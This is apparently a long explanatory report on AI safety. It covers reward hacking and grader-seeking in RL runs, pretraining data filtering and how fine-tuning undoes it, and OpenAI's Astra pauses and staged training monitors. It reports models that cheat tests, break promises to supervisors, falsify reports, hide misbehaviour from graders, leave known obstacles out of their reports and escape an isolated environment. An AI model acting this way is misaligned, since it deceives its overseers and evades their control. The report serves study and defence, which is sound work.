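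The choices were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European Union laws, and set those three against one another. They applied the method to four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. With three style choices, six pairings and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies.

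Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader in every pairing that included it, while the other pairings changed little. This helps to rule out the possibility that later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents, since they would then have followed users or leadership more strongly too. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

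A second experiment looked at honesty instead of style. In a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
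| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, so the late checkpoint usually broke its promise even though it had learned that its developer wanted honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, had similar results. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did, so it had not become dishonest in general.

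Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It reliably identified the targets of the grader and leadership models, but the user model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers think they had trained this model less thoroughly. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that public models get, so the 87% figure describes what this kind of RL can produce, not how often public models break promises.

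Reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. When choosing between two ways of writing a list in code, which has nothing to do with cheating, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

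They connect this with a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that training on overt reward hacking also increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate aim from doing the task. If so, a developer who tolerates cheating on programming tests because it looks harmless may be changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

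### Are the tasks to blame?

A more optimistic reading is that the model is doing what it was trained to do, and that the training rewarded the wrong thing. On this view, the misbehaviour will go away if the developer fixes the impossible task, closes the loophole and corrects the scorer. A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, and faulty tasks clearly played a part both in its training runs and in the attack on Hugging Face.

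In an experiment at Anthropic, better scoring helped keep a model from learning to misbehave. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to question other models and find their hidden bad behaviours. Their first two scoring methods rated each investigation separately, and the model learned to hack both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included models without hidden bad behaviours in the training. The new method was harder to hack, and the trained model rarely raised false alarms. A small model trained this way matched the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure.

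RL does not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Outsiders can check every step of this work, though Olmo 3 probably went through much less RL than o3 did. Together with the large difference between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, the result suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model and how its developers train it. This is encouraging because developers can change how they train.

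But repairing a scorer does not undo what the model has already learned from it. Suppose the developer in the worked example fixes the scorer halfway through training, so that the cheat also scores 0. All eight attempts now score 0 and every advantage is 0, so training on this task neither strengthens nor weakens the cheat. To weaken it, the developer needs tasks on which honest attempts can succeed, or a penalty for cheating. If the cheat scores −1, the average is −0.125, the cheat's advantage is −0.875 and each honest failure gets +0.125, the reverse of the original update.

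Developers also have to find a loophole before they can close it, so patching works best against crude cheats that are easy to see. OpenAI reports that reward hacks have become more complex as its models have become more capable, and that the large number of tasks makes it hard to ensure that each can be solved as intended.

The harder problem is that training with a perfect scorer would not favor a model that aims to do the task over one that seeks reward, because both would do everything right and score equally well. Someone who blames the tasks can fairly answer that a model that always does the right thing is good enough. Højmark and colleagues reply that the difference matters when the grader is wrong or absent, which is common in real work, where nobody scores most of what an employee's coding agent does.

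The evidence so far supports patching as a fix for individual cheats, but not as a complete remedy. The gpt-oss-120b result is the best reason for doubt, because training on cheating changed the model's behaviour on a choice where there was nothing to patch. The evidence for a general habit still comes mainly from a few models, and tests did not find one in Olmo 3, so developers should test their own models instead of assuming either answer.

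### What a test of the finished model misses

A developer that looks for misbehaviour only after training can still catch some of it. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, METR found the highest rate of cheating it had detected in any public model run with the same agent software. But reward-seeking is difficult to catch at that point, because a safety test is also a kind of grader. In the promise experiment, a tester who convinced both checkpoints that honesty was what counted would have seen the early one break 24% of its promises and the late one 9%, and might have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

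Ordinary performance scores may not show that a model is learning to misbehave. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models could learn a shortcut, such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, or changing a score they had access to. In some cases, the normal performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer checking only that score would have seen no sign of a problem.

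Written reasoning helps, but it is incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that such unspoken reasoning increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is good evidence that the representation was affecting its behaviour. Anthropic detected the increase in unspoken reasoning by comparing measurements from different points in training, which it could not have done with the finished model alone.

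Early measurements also help a developer find the cause of misbehaviour. If cheating starts to rise after a new set of tasks enters training, the developer can inspect those tasks, remove the bad ones and go back to a checkpoint from before the rise. A developer that only measures at the end of a run has to search everything the model practised on. Going back to an old checkpoint, if it kept one, means losing all the training since then, which makes a quick repair of the finished model tempting.

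Quick repairs can fail in ways that are hard to detect. Qureshi describes experiments by the AI researcher Owain Evans and colleagues in which corrective training made misaligned models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests. The misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the original training. One model was trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes of other kinds. It behaved well in general but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt was not about food. A tester who did not know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about the sea.

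Removing the examples that look responsible for a bad behaviour and training again does not always work either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a Gemini model trained to imitate answers written by another model, its teacher. Its unwanted behaviours included confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, leaving the examples out did not remove these behaviours, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. The training used imitation, not RL, so the finding may not fully carry over to RL.

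Monitoring during training can miss misbehaviour if the developer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its major RL runs before the attack on Hugging Face, but it found much of what it later reported by searching old records for behaviour it had since learned to recognise. To get an early warning, a developer has to track how serious the misbehaviour is as well as how often it happens, and have people read some of the strangest episodes during the run.

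## What safeguards can be built into a model during training?

Finding a dangerous ability or a harmful tendency early helps only if the developer can do something about it. The most familiar safeguards are refusal training and classifiers that screen requests and answers. These are added late, and they leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. A user may extract that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusals. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

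Before release, safeguards added late are also often missing or switched off. A developer can instead change what the model learns by removing text from the pretraining data, adding text to it, or changing what reinforcement learning (RL) rewards. Even a helpful-only model cannot recite a fact it never learned. But the developer has to choose the pretraining data before the model exists, and that choice is expensive to reverse.

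### Taking dangerous knowledge out of the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models trained on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first searches every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents pass this search and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those that look dangerous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

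For most of the training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier to be cautious and discarded every document that the word search flagged, 8.4% of the total. They then tested the models on biology questions used as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

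Anthropic got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

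Tests found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. This experiment is a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, because the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to remove.

Chen and colleagues tried their classifiers on artificial documents, and the one that best recognised harmful documents used a large, costly model. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. So a developer can't judge a filter by the classifier's accuracy alone. It has to train a model on the filtered data and test it, which takes time before the main run.

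Removing whole documents is crude, since a news story about a war may contain one paragraph about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant words and phrases. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With whole documents filtered, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. With tokens filtered, it did only as well as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions and lost a little of its knowledge of biology.

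The slowdown was greater for larger models, which is encouraging for using the method on frontier models. But the slowdown is a relative measure. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same widening gap in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subject they were supposed to lack. A filtered frontier model could be far behind its unfiltered counterpart and still have enough knowledge to be dangerous.

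There is little evidence on how well filtering works in commercial models. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its downloadable model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies keep their pretraining methods secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the filter was poor or the method fails on stronger models.

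Some commercial filters do not target weapons knowledge. Beam's developer removed duplicate text, sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data, but left filtering for particular harms to future models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A company's statement that it filters its data "for safety" is therefore weak evidence that it removes weapons knowledge.

### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

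O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text, over about 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning what had been filtered out. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a customer with no harmful intent might. The filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

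The *Deep Ignorance* filter's resistance to being undone looks less impressive when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could undo the filter with less than $100 of computing. Getting the text is the hard part. The biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a project whose data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That difficulty should stop many amateurs, but it would be a much smaller obstacle for a state that had stolen a frontier model's weights.

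Filtering training data gives little protection against fine-tuning when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained specialised models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict the properties of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest filtered models were clearly worse than unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, mostly those of retroviruses, but about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 in computing time for the largest model.

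Developers may be able to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which trains the model during pretraining not to predict the removed material correctly. In a model of about a billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in, this raised the fine-tuning needed to undo the safeguard from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, a 21-fold increase but still only 0.01% of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

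The filtered model in *DETER* relearned the filtered material after training on about a three-thousandth as much text as the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because one experiment measured how well a model predicts medical text and the other measured how well it answers questions about a different subject. Even so, neither number is a reliable measure of how well filtering works in general.

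An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in a prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages, which is a good reason to combine the two methods. However, no combination withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

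This is a serious objection now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues answer that someone who can search for a document could also read it without the model's help. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that finds 50 papers, works out which ones matter and explains them to a beginner. O'Brien has since warned that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve.

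### The science that goes with it

Knowledge that helps people design pathogens also helps them make vaccines, so a broader filter removes more useful science. The tests in these experiments may understate that loss, because a model can keep its score on college biology questions and still become much less useful to a virologist. O'Brien and colleagues limited the damage by replacing some of the removed documents with scientific ones that their classifier had approved, but someone still has to decide which virology counts as legitimate.

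There may be no clear line between harmful and defensive hacking skills, because finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the finder plans to repair it or attack it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists how to separate attack from defence as an unsolved problem. Hacking also depends heavily on skills that a model practises in RL, which filtering pretraining text does not remove. None of the safeguards tested in the experiments described here would have done much to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

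Roland and colleagues, from AE Studio, Anthropic and other organizations, try to store dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. Their method, GRAM, adds a module, or small group of extra neurons, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module learns from it, often while the rest of the network is frozen. Deleting the module later removes most of what the model learned from that text.

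The GRAM experiments used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The text on each subject was about 0.25% the size of the general data. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and malicious fine-tuning recovered about as little of the knowledge as it did from a model trained on filtered data. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, while filtering would need 16 runs. GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to real training conditions.

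This could let a vetted laboratory use a model with virology knowledge while everyone else gets one without it. It would protect better against misuse by customers than against theft, because the developer would still hold a complete copy with every module in place, and a thief would target that copy. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that it may be impossible to separate some abilities cleanly from general knowledge with any method. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

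### Adding examples of good conduct

Filtering is less promising as a way to make a model behave well. A particular fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, but rudeness, lying and going along with a bad request appear throughout human writing, and a model doesn't need precise information to do any of them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for biology in their experiments but has worked poorly for toxic language in other experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

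A model may need to be trained on examples of bad conduct to recognise it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites research arguing that pretraining on toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes the behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Similarly, a model trained without material on a subject might fail to recognise which questions about it to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this and found that models trained with medical tokens filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than ordinary models did. Models trained with whole documents filtered out learned this poorly and also refused many harmless requests. The task was probably easy for the token-filtered models because it only required telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

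Some researchers therefore keep the bad material and change how they present it to the model. An early version was conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues studied in 2023. The developer puts a label in front of each piece of text marking it as good or bad, and later asks the model for the good kind. But Chen and colleagues point out that the model still learns the bad kind, and that a jailbreak might bring it out.

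*Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having an AI model rewrite harmful text. In one version, the model writes a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. They discuss all the original ideas, but the parent rephrases anything harmful and explains why it is sensitive. Pretraining on such text should teach a new model both the facts and why they call for care.

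The results so far are mixed. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several of these models, which have fewer than 2 billion parameters. The models trained on filtered data were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than those trained on unfiltered data, and prompts containing many bad examples could also mislead them. This is disappointing if early training was meant to make good conduct permanent, though models this small may have little conduct to preserve.

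People have written a great deal about machines that deceive or turn on their makers, and a model that learns to predict such text might come to behave like those machines. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, with only a marginal loss of ability.

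This is the best evidence that pretraining can affect a model's behavior as well as its knowledge, because the models differed in their pretraining data and the effect ran in both directions. The difference shrank after post-training but did not disappear. It might shrink further in a long RL run, which rewards what works rather than what the model saw in pretraining. Good examples in pretraining may give a model a better starting point, but they don't fix a scorer that rewards cheating.

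### Changing what reinforcement learning rewards

The most direct correction is to penalise cheating. The developer can add a second grader, often another AI model, that reads each attempt and takes points away for unsafe or dishonest behaviour. It will miss some cheats. Suppose a cheat scores 1 when the grader misses it and −c when the grader catches it, and the grader catches it with probability q. The average score for cheating is then:

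(1 − q) − qc

If the honest attempts all fail and score 0, cheating stops paying when q is greater than 1/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a detected cheat | Share of cheats the grader must catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | All of them |
| 1 | More than 50% |
| 4 | More than 20% |
| 9 | More than 10% |

A heavy penalty can make up for a weak grader, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. If the grader mistakes an honest solution for a cheat, that solution scores −9 instead of 1, and training pushes the model away from good work. The average also hides differences between cheats. A cheat that the grader never catches still earns the full reward, however large the penalty. Researchers have found that training a model against visible signs of misbehaviour can teach it to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop. The developer therefore needs some checks whose results do not affect the reward.

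Better tasks reduce the need for penalties. A developer can remove tasks that a model cannot complete honestly, or keep a few and reward the model for clearly reporting that they are impossible. The second option is useful because real work includes impossible tasks, and a model trained only on solvable ones has never been rewarded for stopping. However, the developer needs reliable labels for which tasks are impossible, or the model may learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

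The developer can also change the instructions the model is given during training. In the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that learned to reward hack also misbehaved in unrelated situations, but this largely stopped when the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission learns less about breaking rules than one that cheats against its instructions. The method takes almost no extra effort, but it does not stop the cheating itself, so it is best used as a backup for loopholes that the developer has not found.

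Developers can also train a model's conduct separately. Beam's developer trained two teacher models from the same pretrained checkpoint, one by large-scale RL and the other, a safety teacher, on data about the principles the model should follow. It then trained the final model to learn from both. This approach lets a developer revise the safety teacher without repeating the pretraining. But the final model may learn any cheating the RL teacher picked up, along with its abilities.

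### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI announced changes of most of these kinds in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It said it would add more pretraining material on how an agent should act safely, including the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access, and on values and limits in general. It also said it would filter artificial training data more strictly. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so bad behaviour in one model could otherwise pass to the next through the training data.

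OpenAI's plans for RL were more detailed. It would use graders that check for misaligned behaviour across its RL training, and improve them so that they work in more environments. More of the training would cover harm to outside systems. OpenAI would also train models to be more honest about what they have done and where they have failed, and to resist messages from unverified channels, like the notes on the agents' message board.

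OpenAI also promised thresholds for intervening in an RL run, based on how severe the misbehaviour is. It may contain the problem immediately, correct it while the run continues, or correct it before the next run starts. Setting these rules in advance is useful because staff would otherwise have to decide under pressure, as they did with the alarm in June. But in its account, OpenAI does not specify what kind or amount of misbehaviour triggers each response, so outsiders cannot check whether the company keeps to its thresholds.

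OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had put its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale to gather evidence of alignment. Smaller runs are a sensible place to try new rewards because mistakes are less serious, but they are weaker evidence of how the largest run will go, since more capable models find more complex reward hacks.

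By September, OpenAI said it had trained its Astra model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would also block some legitimate security work. OpenAI described these measures alongside extra monitoring and misuse protections, so even a clear improvement in Astra's behaviour would not show how much the training had contributed.

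### What has to come early, and what can wait

The methods differ in how long a developer can put them off and in how well they survive if someone else gets the weights.

| Safeguard | Latest good time to add it | If someone else has the weights | Changing it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous knowledge | Before pretraining | Lasts until someone supplies the missing material | Easy to add knowledge, very costly to remove more |
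| Removable modules | Before pretraining | Works only if the copy lacks the module | Easy to switch a subject on or off |
| Examples of good conduct | Pretraining | Uncertain | Possible in later training, perhaps with less effect |
| Better rewards and tasks | Before each RL run | Fine-tuning can probably undo it | Possible, but old habits may remain |
| Refusal training | Before anyone relies on it | Quick to undo | Fairly cheap |
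| Classifiers | Before the first risky use | Easy to remove | Cheap, at any time |

The case for starting early is clearest for filtering. At 1% of the compute, filtering the data for a $200 million training run would cost about $2 million, not counting the trial runs needed to find a good filter or the value of any scientific knowledge lost. A developer that decided after pretraining to remove the knowledge thoroughly would have to pay for most of the run again. Filtering should also take a smaller share of the compute for larger models, because the work depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

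Only the original developer can build safeguards into a model during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that data curation and safety training require large datasets, a great deal of compute and access to the training process, whereas prompts and filters on inputs and outputs do not. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add a classifier, but it can't change what the model has already learned.

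Developers need to check rewards and tasks before a reinforcement learning (RL) run because each time a model is rewarded for cheating, it becomes more likely to cheat again. They can still correct this afterwards with more training, and sometimes that will be enough, but by then nobody may know how far the habit has spread.

Classifiers work as well when added late as when added early, and adding them late is better for jailbreaks because developers can update them when attackers find new tricks. The same is true of a product's standing instructions. Both still have to be in place before the first risky use, which may be a hacking test or an employee's coding session months before release.

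The value of the early methods depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. If it keeps the weights secure and screens every request, filtering the training data adds a second layer of protection but may remove scientific knowledge that customers could use. If it plans to publish the weights, users will be able to run the model without its classifiers from the day of release, and to remove most of its refusal training soon after. The gaps in the model's knowledge are then the strongest protection left, at least until someone gathers the missing material.

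## How do developers test, watch and hold back unreleased models?

Careful data and better rewards make a harmful model less likely, but they can fail, so a developer also has to test the model, watch what it does in training and internal use, and stop when the results are bad. Most leading companies have written rules for this in their safety frameworks. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the strictest part of its framework for the first time, to a model called Astra.

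### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, introduced in 2023 and revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the lower level, High, until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches the upper level, Critical, also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

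A model counts as Critical for hacking if, without human guidance, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. The comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes both companies' 2025 wording. Anthropic promised a written case that identifies the main risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" and explains how the company has reduced them. Google DeepMind promised a response plan that a suitable company body would review and approve.

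| Framework | Trigger | What has to follow | What the company judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model "reaches" the High threshold | Safeguards before deployment | Whether they "sufficiently" minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | "a model under development reaches a Critical capability threshold" | Safeguards during development as well | The same, for work inside the company |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A capability threshold for AI research | A written case about misalignment | Whether the risk is at "acceptable levels" |
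| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "When alert thresholds are reached" | A response plan | Which company body is "appropriate" to approve it |

Anthropic has since come to rely much less on thresholds and more on scheduled risk reports, which it produces every three to six months. Its staff held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before internal use because early results worried them, though no threshold required it.

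The companies make most of the important decisions themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also decides what counts as "many" systems and which ones are well protected. Many of the policies that METR compared promise to halt development if a worrying ability appears before its safeguards are ready, but that promise depends on the company's willingness to notice the ability.

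A threshold can also be set too high. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If the research model deserved the same rating, the framework required safeguards before release but no extra ones during development, and OpenAI was not planning to release the model.

OpenAI has since accepted that its framework needs to cover more of development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration.

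In November OpenAI described a system with three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. This is close to protection before internal use, the second of the three versions of early safety work, though the reviewers still work for the company.

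### Astra, from August to November

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It made this public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not shown that Astra was Critical, but it applied the stricter rules anyway, which is sensible when a result is uncertain and a mistake could do serious harm.

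OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called Astra possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over hacking. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public for the same reason in April, so the claim holds only for slowing development, not for delaying release.

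On 18 August OpenAI disclosed how much other work it had stopped because of the attack on Hugging Face. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining jobs one at a time. It also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At the time of the disclosure, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting for more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

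Misalignment was reportedly another reason for the slowdown, alongside security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report by the journalist Alex Heath that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. Better isolation limits what a misaligned model can do, but a developer that sees misalignment in several models also has a problem with its training.

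On 26 August, OpenAI said the large run was still on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains only that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It gives no test result or measurable condition that allowed the restart, so an outsider can't tell how close the decision was.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

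The same announcement said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and that its most advanced hacking abilities would go first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the first group to get access included the US government and companies in OpenAI's programme for trusted security users. OpenAI declined to name the companies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed the model by some weeks.

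On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The launch came 27 days after the first warning and two days after the confirmed Critical rating. OpenAI could launch so soon after the rating because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model rather than a ban, and the company had started on them in August, before the rating was confirmed. The weak point is that OpenAI set the standard, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra had passed.

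OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, and Axios noted that this could include long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

In another pause, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This was a better result than in July, because OpenAI itself noticed the problem and stopped the work. But two months of hardening had not closed every gap, and OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

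During that pause, news outlets reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

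The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that these tests can change what a company does. OpenAI had delayed the first Astra because of its capabilities, then released it after adding protections. It gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, because the model failed tests of its behavior. OpenAI still released other models in the family, as its news page *Safety* lists GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra among its releases.

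GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card, in which OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean the company is falling behind, because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading over time. A comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra would be the most useful, since it would show whether the new model had fixed the faults that made GPT-6.1 Astra fail.

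### How OpenAI watches a training run

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier RL runs and most of its employees' coding agents, because it considered these the riskiest uses. It did not monitor the tests in which the attack on Hugging Face began. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

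The system that OpenAI adopted in August works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They are cheap enough to run all the time.
2. If a detector finds something worrying, it passes the case to larger AI models. These read the model's actions, its written reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events, looking for things like data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
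3. If the case still looks serious, the system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitors first picking up the activity.
4. For the most severe alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI requires this for all RL training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools.

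In June, staff traced an alarm to a hacking test and let the test continue, a decision that went wrong. Step 4 instead requires a pause if an alarm turns out to be real or if nobody can explain it in time, so a tired engineer on call no longer has to argue for stopping an expensive run.

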